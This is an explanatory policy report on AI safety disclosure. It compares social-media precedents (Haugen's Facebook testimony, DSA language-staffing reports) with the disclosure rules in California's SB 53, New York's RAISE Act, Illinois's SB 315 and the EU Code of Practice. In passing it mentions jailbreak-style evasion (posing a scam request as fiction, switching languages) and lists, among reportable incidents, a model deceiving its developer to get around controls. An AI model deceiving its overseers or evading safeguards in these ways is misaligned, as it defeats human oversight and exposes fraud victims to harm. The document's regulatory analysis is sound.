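# What AI developers should have to disclose about safety: engineering practice, spending, and coverage by language and market

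## What a safety disclosure is and whom it serves

A safety disclosure is information about safety that an AI developer gives to the public, a regulator or an outside auditor. It may be voluntary or required by law. It can be a single number, such as how many employees work on preventing misuse, or a long technical document about one model. Safety has a broad meaning here. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a UK government catalogue of company practices, defines it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". This covers both a chatbot that helps a scammer write to pensioners and a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

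Most debate about disclosure concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question, so its developer cannot list every use in advance. Several laws now require these companies to publish something about safety, but there is much less agreement on exactly what they should publish, partly because "safety work" covers many different jobs.

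### The layers of an AI product

A commercial AI product has several parts, although people talk about "the AI" as one thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, distinguishes the model from the system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

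Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write text messages that pretend to be from a bank and ask customers for their account numbers. The chatbot's lowest layer is the model, which engineers train on a very large amount of text and other data. Safety work can begin before training, when engineers can remove some harmful material from the data. This does little to prevent fraud, because a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fake one.

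Refusal training comes next. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model further towards the answers they preferred. This teaches it, among other things, to decline requests that company policy forbids. Engineers also invent attacks, such as presenting the bank request as a scene in a novel, and train the model to refuse those too. Somebody has to write the policy, recruit and instruct the raters, devise the attacks, and check that the model still answers honest questions from bank employees.

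Classifiers are separate programs that scan the model's prompts and answers, and block or flag anything that resembles a known kind of misuse. They catch some of what refusal training misses, but they add computing cost. The developer has to choose how sensitive to make them, since a stricter setting stops more fraud but also more innocent messages.

Safeguards also include product features such as age checks, identity checks for sensitive uses, caps on how much one account can send, and limits on which tools the AI may operate. In the bank example, a cap on bulk messages might do more good than any classifier. The last safeguard is human review, in which staff read flagged conversations and complaints, close accounts, and tell the engineers what got through.

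Developers stack these layers because each one can fail. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this strategy by its usual name, defence-in-depth, in which one safeguard may still succeed where another fails. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one bad request in ten, and they fail independently, only one in a hundred gets through both. But if the company built both from mostly English examples, both may miss the same request in Swahili, and the one-in-a-hundred figure applies only to English.

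What is true of one layer may therefore not be true of the whole product. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) makes the related argument that safety testing should cover the deployed system, including whether its safety mechanisms hold, and not just the model in isolation. The layers may also belong to different companies. For example, a retailer can build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, with or without adding its own reviewers. And when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the developer's classifiers and reviewers do not come with them. Readers can learn very little from an accurate disclosure if it does not name the layer and the product it covers.

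### Documents, tests and coverage

Frontier developers publish much of their safety information in two documents, the safety framework and the system card. A safety framework contains a developer's rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. The rules usually take an if-then form. For example, if a model is found to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company will apply specified security and monitoring measures. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. It is also called a model card or, in law, a transparency report or model report. An outsider can compare what the system card reports with the commitments in the framework to check, at least roughly, whether the company kept them.

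Much of a system card consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. To test refusals, an evaluator might send a thousand forbidden requests and count how many the model fulfils. The violation rate is the share of test prompts that draw an answer the developer's own policy forbids, so if the model fulfils 30 of the thousand, the rate is 3%. The rate depends on which requests are sent and whether the classifiers are switched on.

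Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. It matters because a model can leak, be stolen or cause damage without ever going on sale. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that earlier writers count only models available exclusively to the developer. They themselves would count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Their definition is more useful because, under the narrower one, a company could put a model on sale and drop it from its reports on internal deployment while still using it to write code for its successor.

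A safeguard's language coverage is the set of languages in which the developer has tested it and found that it meets a stated standard. This set is usually much smaller than the set of languages the model can write. Market coverage is the set of countries, products and user groups for which the developer has switched the safeguard on. A safeguard can have one kind of coverage without the other. For example, a developer may have a fraud classifier that works well in Portuguese but leave it off in Brazil, or may switch it on there even though it works badly in Portuguese.

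### Why outsiders ask

A developer knows which tests it ran, which results it did not publish, and how many people it assigned to the work and for how long. A user sees only a text box, a company buying the product sees a contract and perhaps a system card, and a government may see little more than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this gap as a main obstacle to managing AI risk. It also describes a problem of incentives, since many harms fall on people who are not the developer's customers. A pensioner who receives a fake bank message written with a chatbot may never have used the chatbot. A developer that cuts a month of testing can release its product a month sooner, and nobody outside can easily tell.

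*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three purposes for reporting. It spreads awareness of risks, it lets policymakers see what they are regulating, and it gives developers a reason to improve, because outsiders who can verify developers' claims can also see who is lagging. But a company that knows which figure the public will see has a reason to improve that figure, and the easiest way to do so may not make anyone safer.

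Disclosure also has drawbacks. A precise account of a classifier's weak points would help people evade it, and competitors can learn from spending and staffing plans. Disclosures also take time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, thinks the burden is small for the facts he would have companies share before a training run, because they already have them. This is persuasive for training dates and expected compute (processing capacity, often measured for a training run as the total number of calculations the chips perform). It is less persuasive for figures a company may never have compiled, such as its safety spending in each language.

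### Four readers

How serious these drawbacks are depends on who receives the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats who should receive information as a separate question from what should be disclosed.

The public includes users, business customers, journalists and academics. A clear disclosure helps a school choose between two homework chatbots and lets a reporter test whether an age check works as the company describes. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour publication, because citizens, journalists and researchers are often the first to spot a technology's harms. But the public cannot demand the underlying records, so it can catch a false claim about something visible in the product but would struggle to catch one about a budget.

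A regulator can demand records if the law allows it. Bommasani and colleagues name three uses that a government has for the information: checking AI products before it buys them, designing rules that fit what companies actually do, and directing limited enforcement staff to the right targets. Each use also depends on the recipient's abilities, since a confidential report protects nobody if no one in the office can understand it. Kolt and colleagues want a government body that can keep secrets, understand the technical content, act on it and stay impartial, and they admit that governments will need time to build this capacity.

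*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor with that access can compare a published staff count with the payroll, or a published violation rate with the raw test logs, and then tell everyone else whether the claim holds without revealing the confidential information. Without that access, an auditor can verify little more than a diligent journalist could.

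Investors and insurers read safety disclosures to judge how safety affects the company's finances. They want to know whether the company faces lawsuits, whether a regulator might bar it from a market, and how much prevention will cost. They have strong influence because they can withhold capital, question the board or raise premiums. But they do not reliably protect everyone else, because an investor cares about harm to a stranger to the extent that the company may have to pay for it, and may see a rise in safety spending as bad news.

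A company can disclose the same fact to these readers in different forms. Belfield gives the example of computer security. A company could state publicly that its protection meets its own commitments, and tell its home government which level it has reached on a five-level security scale and what measures it has taken. The public could then hold the company to its commitments without the company revealing much that would help a thief.

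### Inputs, processes and outcomes

A safety disclosure can contain three kinds of facts: inputs, processes and outcomes. Inputs are the money, staff and compute a developer puts into safety. Processes are what it did with them, such as which tests it ran before a release and who could stop the launch. Outcomes are the harm that the work prevented. Nobody can observe prevented harm, such as a fraud that did not happen, so in practice outcome figures are either counts of the harm that still occurred or estimates, based on tests, of how often a safeguard fails.

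Hospitals have the same difficulty. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses a similar classification, which it takes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. The ratio of staff to patients measures structure, a category somewhat wider than inputs. The share of diabetic patients whose blood sugar the clinic tested measures process, and the death rate after surgery measures outcome. The death rate depends on many things outside the hospital's control, including how ill the patients were on arrival, and AHRQ warns that the statistical corrections for this are still imperfect. Likewise, a chatbot popular with teenagers and one sold to accountants will have different numbers of incidents even if their makers are equally careful.

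The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators* (2008), written to help prevent chemical accidents, points out that serious accidents are too rare and too varied for a count of past ones to show which precautions work. An organisation can use outcome figures to see whether it got the result it wanted, but it needs a record of its activities to help explain why. The point is stronger for the gravest AI risks, because even a careless developer would probably go most years without a catastrophe.

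A developer can look stronger than a competitor on inputs or outcomes and weaker on process. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each run a chatbot with ten million users, half of them in Brazil. Alder spends $40 million a year on preventing fraud and Birch spends $10 million, so Alder looks stronger on inputs. Birch is ahead on process, because it tests in English and Portuguese before every release, while Alder spent its money on a classifier that it tested only in English. Alder also reports fewer confirmed frauds at the end of the year, 200 to Birch's 900, but its count leaves out every complaint in Portuguese because its reviewers read only English.

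That does not make Birch the safe choice. Its 900 frauds were real, and most of them exploited a weakness that its own tests had found in March and its small team had still not fixed by December. Readers would have admired Birch if they had seen only its testing record, and preferred Alder if they had seen only the fraud count. They would also need the budget to see a possible reason why a known fault went unfixed for nine months.

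A regulator drafting a disclosure rule therefore has to decide what a developer should report about three things: how it does its safety work; how much money, staff and compute go into that work; and whether its safeguards work in every language and market, or mainly for people using the product in English in the United States. The question about coverage applies to inputs, processes and outcomes alike, because a worldwide total for any of them can hide a country that gets almost nothing. Regulators and researchers first raised versions of all three questions with social media companies.

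## The social media precedent: spending, staff and languages

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on civic misinformation and then counter-espionage, left Facebook in May 2021 with thousands of internal documents, which she leaked to *The Wall Street Journal*. Facebook was already publishing figures on how much hate speech it removed, and the leak gave outsiders a way to compare them with the company's internal research. That October, in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told a US Senate subcommittee that regulation had to start with "full access to data for research not directed by Facebook". She compared the company's regulators to a transport department that could watch cars drive down the highway but never crash-test one.

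### Fifty languages and $14 billion

Three weeks later, Haugen gave more specific evidence in London to a committee of MPs and peers examining a draft law on online safety. She testified that Facebook told the public it supported 50 languages, but that most of them got "a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English gets" (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

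A company can truthfully say it supports a language because "support" has no fixed meaning. The company might translate its menus into the language, hire people who can read complaints in it, or build classifiers that find hate speech in it. Haugen said that Ethiopia had six languages and that Facebook supported two of them, with only a few safety systems. She testified that Facebook had no classifiers for hate speech or misinformation in Myanmar because too few people spoke the language.

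A weak moderation system can also remove too much. In one language, which Haugen believed was an Arabic dialect, Facebook's software labelled 76% of counterterrorism posts as terrorism. In a poorly covered language, such software may therefore miss threats and remove posts that condemn them.

Haugen also suspected that systems built mainly for American English were missing things in Britain, though she offered no measurement and said only that she "would be unsurprised". Dean Russell, an MP on the committee, described a Facebook user who wished he had given him a "Glasgow hug", which means a stabbing. Facebook at first responded to a complaint by saying that the comment broke no rules. A reviewer or classifier unfamiliar with the phrase will mistake it for affection, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

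Haugen argued that the real question was whether Facebook should be spending $25 billion or more a year on safety, not whether it was spending $14 billion. Later in the session she gave the company's figure as $4 billion, which may be a slip of the tongue or a transcription error, and nobody on the committee queried it. Her argument holds for either figure. A budget shows effort, but a reader needs to know the size of the problem to judge whether the effort is adequate. However, she gave no method for working out how much was needed, and if a regulator asked the company, it would give an answer that suited itself. The regulator could more usefully ask what the budget did not cover, such as requests for staff that managers refused. Haugen had repeatedly warned that critical teams were short of people, and her managers replied that Facebook achieved unimaginable things with fewer resources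 than anyone would think possible.

According to *Cross-checking Facebook*, written by Rochefort and Rogoff for the campaign group Ranking Digital Rights, the leaked documents also showed that Facebook spent 87% of its budget for combating misinformation on issues and users in the United States, which had about 10% of daily users. The remaining 13% covered the other 90% of users, so Facebook was spending roughly 60 times as much on this work per American user as per user elsewhere.

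The 87% figure is more informative than the $14 billion because it compares two groups of users under one definition of spending. However, it covers only misinformation, and the share could look different if the budget left out outside fact-checkers or contract moderators abroad. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook whistleblower says transparency needed to fix social media ills* (2021) reports that Facebook responded to the leaks by saying it disagreed with Haugen's characterisation of the research and was proud of its work to stop abuse. That response is too broad to test against the 87%. The article also reports that, according to the documents and former employees whom Reuters interviewed, Facebook knew it had too few workers with the language skills to identify objectionable posts in a number of developing countries.

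Haugen wanted the law to make Facebook publish which safety systems it had, which languages each one worked in, and how well each one performed in each language or dialect. She also proposed that the company show samples of posts with the scores its classifiers gave them, so that outsiders who spoke the language could look for mistakes. That December, she told a Reuters conference that without a legal duty, Facebook would do "the bare minimum to minimize PR risk".

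### How a company can report 97% and remove 4%

Haugen's clearest example of a misleading figure was one Facebook already published. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, asked how the company could report a 97% removal rate for hate speech when its own documents suggested its software found only a few percent. She answered that the 97% was a share of what Facebook took down, and that it left out everything Facebook missed.

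Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts. Facebook's software removes 3,880 of them, and moderators remove another 120 after users report them, which makes 4,000 removals. The company can then calculate two percentages:

- Removals that began with software: 3,880 ÷ 4,000 = 97%
- Hateful posts removed: 4,000 ÷ 100,000 = 4%

Both results are correct. The post counts are invented, but the second result falls within the 3% to 5% range that Haugen said she had seen in the documents. Rochefort and Rogoff compare a similar public figure, 95% for 2020, with the same internal range, and they concede that the two are "not technically contradictory".

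The first percentage can also improve while the service gets worse. If Facebook hid the report button and removals after user reports fell from 120 to 40, the software's share would rise to 99%, although 80 more hateful posts would stay online. The percentage can also hide a lack of coverage in a whole language. If 20,000 of the posts were in a language for which Facebook had no classifier, the worldwide figure would still be 97%, but the figure for that language would be zero. So even this poor measure would have given readers some useful information if Facebook had split it by language.

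The second percentage is harder to produce because nobody has a list of all the hateful posts, so a company has to estimate the total by having fluent readers judge a random sample. If they find ten hateful posts among 10,000, and users published 100 million posts in that language, the estimate is 100,000. With only ten cases, the true total could plausibly be half that or nearly double it. A larger sample would narrow the range, but someone who knows the language has to read every added post. A company that has hired no such readers cannot reliably remove hateful posts or find out how many it missed.

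### What Europe made platforms count

The European Union's Digital Services Act turned part of Haugen's list into law. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 42, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA* reproduces, these platforms must report at least every six months on the people they dedicate to content moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States". DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that they must also describe the moderators' qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support. A further clause requires figures for the accuracy of automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages.

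Article 42 requires companies to report on staff and accuracy, but not on spending. In *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen on what social media companies are still hiding*, Haugen told Matsakis that she had expected such laws to be "transformative" because the public had no right to answers even to basic questions, such as how much a company spends on keeping users in one country safe. European users still cannot find that figure in the Article 42 reports.

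They can look up staff numbers. The table gives some of those collected in the *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* by INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate. The numbers come from reports of December 2024 to February 2025.

| Language | Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 |
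| Portuguese | 2,088 | 160 | 264 |
| French | 630 | 509 | 276 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| Maltese | 1 | none listed | none listed |

None of the three listed anyone for Irish. Euronews (2024) had already found TikTok's gap in Maltese and Irish in the company's previous report, alongside its claim to cover at least one official language of every member state. The claim can be true because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland, but coverage in English does not help a user who receives threats in Maltese.

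Relative to population, Meta had almost as many reviewers for Estonian as for German. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, and Germany and Austria together have about 93 million, so there were between four and five reviewers per million people for Estonian and about five for German. But a similar ratio does not give a small team the same coverage. Six people working 40 hours a week each can keep one reader on duty around the clock, with little time to spare for holidays, and that reader has to handle everything from suicide threats to election fraud.

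Researchers could also compare companies, which had been nearly impossible when the only staffing data came from leaks. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language. Relative to volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had fewer moderators than English on every platform, averaging 55% of the English level on YouTube and 7.5% on X. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* adds that 16 million people in the EU, 14% of X's users there, had no moderator for their national language. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common.

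These findings come from reports of 2023 and 2024, and they show only how a company divided its staff. The study compared other languages with English, for which X had 27 moderators per million daily posts. Nobody knows whether that is enough. If it is far too few, a platform could bring every language up to the English level and still protect users poorly in all of them.

### What the numbers could not show

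A count of staff by language depends heavily on whom the company includes under each language. A moderator who reads Czech, Slovak and English can be counted three times, so the figures may add up to more people than the company employs. Some moderators also serve users in other countries. Meta's 3,110 Spanish-language reviewers handle posts from outside the EU as well as within it, and TikTok's eight Croatian moderators also covered Serbian in early 2024.

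In July 2025 the European Commission imposed a common template to make the reports comparable, and it announced the first results in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight platforms' reports from that first round, which covers the second half of 2025, and found problems in all of them. X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Meta, which had listed 212 reviewers for English a year earlier, now counted its whole moderation workforce as proficient in English, with 4% working only in that language. The enormous apparent increase in Meta's English moderation mostly reflects a change in how English moderators are counted.

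YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they did. According to INACH, an earlier YouTube report had used the category both for material that needs no language to judge, such as adult images, and for cases where YouTube could not identify the language. A moderator reviewing a threat in an unidentified language probably cannot understand it, and readers cannot tell how many moderators did each kind of work.

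Staff numbers also leave out the software that now makes most removals. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. The 41% fall in staff could mean that TikTok abandoned some users or that its classifiers had improved enough to replace people. Readers need to know how well the classifiers work in each language to tell which explanation is right.

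The law requires those figures too, but Trujillo and colleagues found that few companies supplied them properly. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, Pinterest supplied none, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave results by country. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures, because a figure for Latvia mixes posts in Latvian with posts in Russian. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of its content, and the law does not require companies to record it. *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of how platforms govern content under the Act, lists the lack of a duty to report the language of moderated content among the law's blind spots.

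The overall accuracy figures are misleading in the same way as the 97%. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% for its automated moderation, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. Precision is the share of the software's removals that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software found, which is close to what Haugen had asked for. Accuracy counts every correct decision, including each harmless post left alone, so it is almost always high because nearly all posts are harmless. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, software that finds 520 of them and wrongly removes 22 others makes 502 mistakes. Its accuracy is 99.95%, although it missed nearly half of the rule-breaking posts.

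YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements. Software that found fewer than two violations in a thousand would be almost useless, so the company may well have calculated the two figures differently. A regulator that asks companies for recall therefore also has to say how to estimate the number of violations they missed.

The EU requires platforms to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database, which provides a check on the platforms' own reports that Facebook's critics lacked in 2021. Trujillo and colleagues compared the totals in the two sources. For posts that YouTube restricted on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, its report listed 29.95 million actions and the database listed 0.17 million. The regulator can't tell from the comparison which number is right, but can see where to start asking questions.

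### Asking questions by legal notice

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can send a company a legal notice that compels it to answer the regulator's own questions about safety staff, resources and the languages they cover. Collins said in London that official statistics were so misleading that a regulator first had to learn which questions to ask, and notices suit that problem. A fixed template makes companies easier to compare, but they can learn to fill it in to their advantage. With a notice, the regulator can ask what a company means by "language-agnostic" and which staff it counted twice.

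A disclosure can be useful even if it only shows that a company lacks a safety system. Haugen recounted that, according to a government source, Facebook had said it did not track self-harm content and so did not know who was seeing too much of it. She thought a company forced to list its safety systems would have to explain why it had none for self-harm.

The Commissioner has also sent notices to AI companion services, whose chatbots act as a friend or partner. So companies whose own software writes the messages have already received questions first designed for companies that host other people's posts.

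### From posts to chatbot answers

An AI developer can repeat most of the social media companies' errors. It can announce that its chatbot supports 50 languages after testing its safeguards in only five, or publish a worldwide safety budget that is spent almost entirely on English. If it publishes a count of safety staff, it has to decide whom to include, as Meta did.

The number of moderators per language is less useful for AI than for social media. Many people may see a post on a social network, so a moderator who removes it an hour later can still prevent much of the harm. A chatbot answers one user within seconds, and no moderator reads the answer first. It may also answer in languages its developer never decided to offer, because a model can learn some Estonian from Estonian text in its training data. Hiring ten Estonian moderators would not by itself make the chatbot refuse to write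 a fake bank message in Estonian.

Facebook's 97% formula would be even more misleading for a chatbot. The person who asked for the fake bank message has no reason to report it, and the pensioner who receives it probably does not know that a chatbot wrote it. With so few user reports, the developer's software will account for close to 100% of the cases caught, however many it misses.

AI developers can measure what share of forbidden requests a model refuses in a test more easily than platforms can measure what share of hateful posts they catch. Facebook had to estimate how many hateful posts existed, but an evaluator who tests refusals in Estonian chooses the forbidden requests and so knows exactly how many the model should refuse. The test still takes fluent speakers to check the requests and judge the answers, and a real fraudster in Tallinn may use slang or a local scam that the test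 doesn't include. Staff who can read flagged conversations and complaints in Estonian may spot those cases and add them to the next test, so a developer could usefully report how many such staff it has.

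## What current laws require, item by item

Four sets of rules now determine most of what the largest AI developers must disclose about safety. Three are state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the fourth is the European Union's AI Act, along with a code of practice that explains how a company can comply. Most of the required information concerns how a company assesses and controls the risk of a catastrophe. None of the four requires a developer to count the staff who can read a particular language, such as Estonian.

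### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply to large developers.

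Each large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. The developer must explain how it draws on national and international standards, which thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it reviews those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The other six topics are outside assessors, updates to the framework, protection of unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, internal governance, and the risks of the company's own use of its models.

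SB 53 leaves the substance of a safety framework to the developer. It requires the developer to describe its thresholds but sets none itself. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, points out that the framework is still binding, because California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer of them.

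The second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must include seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. SB 53 does not define "summary", so a company could describe forty tests in forty pages or in one paragraph.

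Developers do not have to issue a transparency report for a model they use only in-house, because that duty begins when they make the model available to others. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty also covers internal use of models that are on sale, so it avoids the gap that Charnock and colleagues saw in narrower definitions of internal deployment. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a copy of a legislative committee's analysis, lists the switch to confidential submission among the late changes.

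Frontier developers of any size also have to report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

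If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The public cannot obtain incident reports through a records request but will get an annual summary without company names. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that follows California's almost word for word, with the same thresholds, ten framework topics and transparency report contents.

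The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while a Californian framework describes how the company "approaches" it. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office must also agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, which in California the company can set for itself.

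Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" in New York and renew it every two years. It must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but doesn't have to include anything about safety. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, from which readers can infer that each has passed both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. None of the state laws comes closer than this to making a figure for compute or money public.

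New York's office may also consider further reporting requirements that it decides would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples are information about what follows an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. The list is open-ended, so the office could plausibly ask for staff numbers or test results in Spanish without a new law, although a developer might argue in court that this went beyond the Act's purpose.

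Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies a yearly independent audit of large developers as its main addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again has the same thresholds and lists of contents. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours.

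In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The section on transparency reports sets no later start date, so the seven basic items seem to be due from 2027. It is less clear when the summaries are due, because they describe assessments under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028.

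Developers must publish these summaries in a machine-readable format. The law's stated purpose for this format is to help people verify claims about models. Researchers could then collect every company's summaries automatically, but they could not compare the results unless companies ran similar tests, and the law does not prescribe any. Europe had this problem with social media reports even after it imposed a common template.

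All three laws apply to the company that trains the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. RAISE therefore doesn't require a retailer that removes safeguards from its customer-service chatbot to disclose anything, and the developer's transparency report doesn't have to mention the retailer.

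### The EU's AI Act and its code

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer that offers such a model in the EU must meet the Act's safety duties unless the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver.

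The Act states the duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show the AI Office by other means that it complies. The Commission has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission therefore could not penalise a company for an inadequate report in the first year, but by December 2026 it can.

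Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory produces a framework and a model report. The framework sets measurable tiers of risk and describes the protections the company would need at each. It also estimates when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. None of the US laws require this estimate.

The model report is much more detailed than a Californian transparency report. The developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that justification, and how it decided to proceed. It must describe all its safety measures and their limitations, and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can judge some of the answers for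 itself.

Signatories send the AI Office the model report by the time they put the model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim version by then. If the model is among their most capable, they must normally update the report at least every six months. They publish only summaries of their framework and model report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also contrasts the public reports California requires with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

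### The requirements side by side

The table shows what each regime requires on engineering practice, money, staff, compute, languages and markets. Its last column covers only the Code's safety and security chapter, which deals with part of a developer's obligations under the AI Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE (from January 2027) | Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
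|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering practice | Public framework on ten topics; public summaries of risk assessments and results | Same topics, "in detail"; same summaries | Same topics from 2028; machine-readable summaries | Full framework and model report to the AI Office; public summaries only where necessary |
| Money | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Description of evaluation teams' resources, to the AI Office; no amount |
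| Staff | No headcount | No headcount | No headcount; from 2028, auditors assess the role of responsible senior staff | Who is responsible for which risks; description of evaluation teams' resources; no headcount |
| Compute | No amount | No amount | No amount | Description of evaluation teams' resources; no amount |
| Languages the model supports | Public list | Public list | Public list | Nothing |
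| Safeguard performance by language | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No breakdown; any relevant results go to the AI Office |
| Availability of safeguards by country | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Differences between model versions, but not between countries |

### Supported languages and tested languages

The state laws' only requirement about language is that developers list the languages a model supports. SB 53's main section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not require a California developer to say whether it has tested its safeguards in those languages or how well they work. New York and Illinois copied the requirement without adding to it.

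A developer could list 50 supported languages and then report that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, even though it tested the model only in English. The legal ban on misleading statements might cover the two claims together, because the refusal rate concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. It would probably not cover an exaggerated list of languages on its own.

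SB 53 does not define "supported" either, so developers can use the word as loosely as Facebook did. The list of supported languages is still useful, because outsiders can compare it with the languages in the system card's safety tests and ask about any that are missing.

The EU chapter's rules on safety tests don't mention languages. But they require evaluators to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and to test safeguards against attempts to get around them. Switching to another language is an easy way to attempt this, so a careful signatory would test for it, and the relevant results would then go into the model report.

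The AI Office might not notice if a signatory had barely tested languages other than English. If a tenth of the prompts in an evaluation are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, the chance that five random samples contain no Portuguese is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The Office can ask for more samples, but it would have to think of checking language coverage first.

The rules require even less information about countries. A Californian transparency report must include general restrictions on use, which might reveal that a company does not offer its model in Brazil, but would not reveal that it offers the model there with its fraud classifier switched off. In the EU, a signatory must describe the versions of a model that are on the market or in use and how their protections against systemic risk differ. This would reveal a version with weaker protections, but the signatory does not have to report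 which countries' users receive it.

### What the EU Code requires on resources

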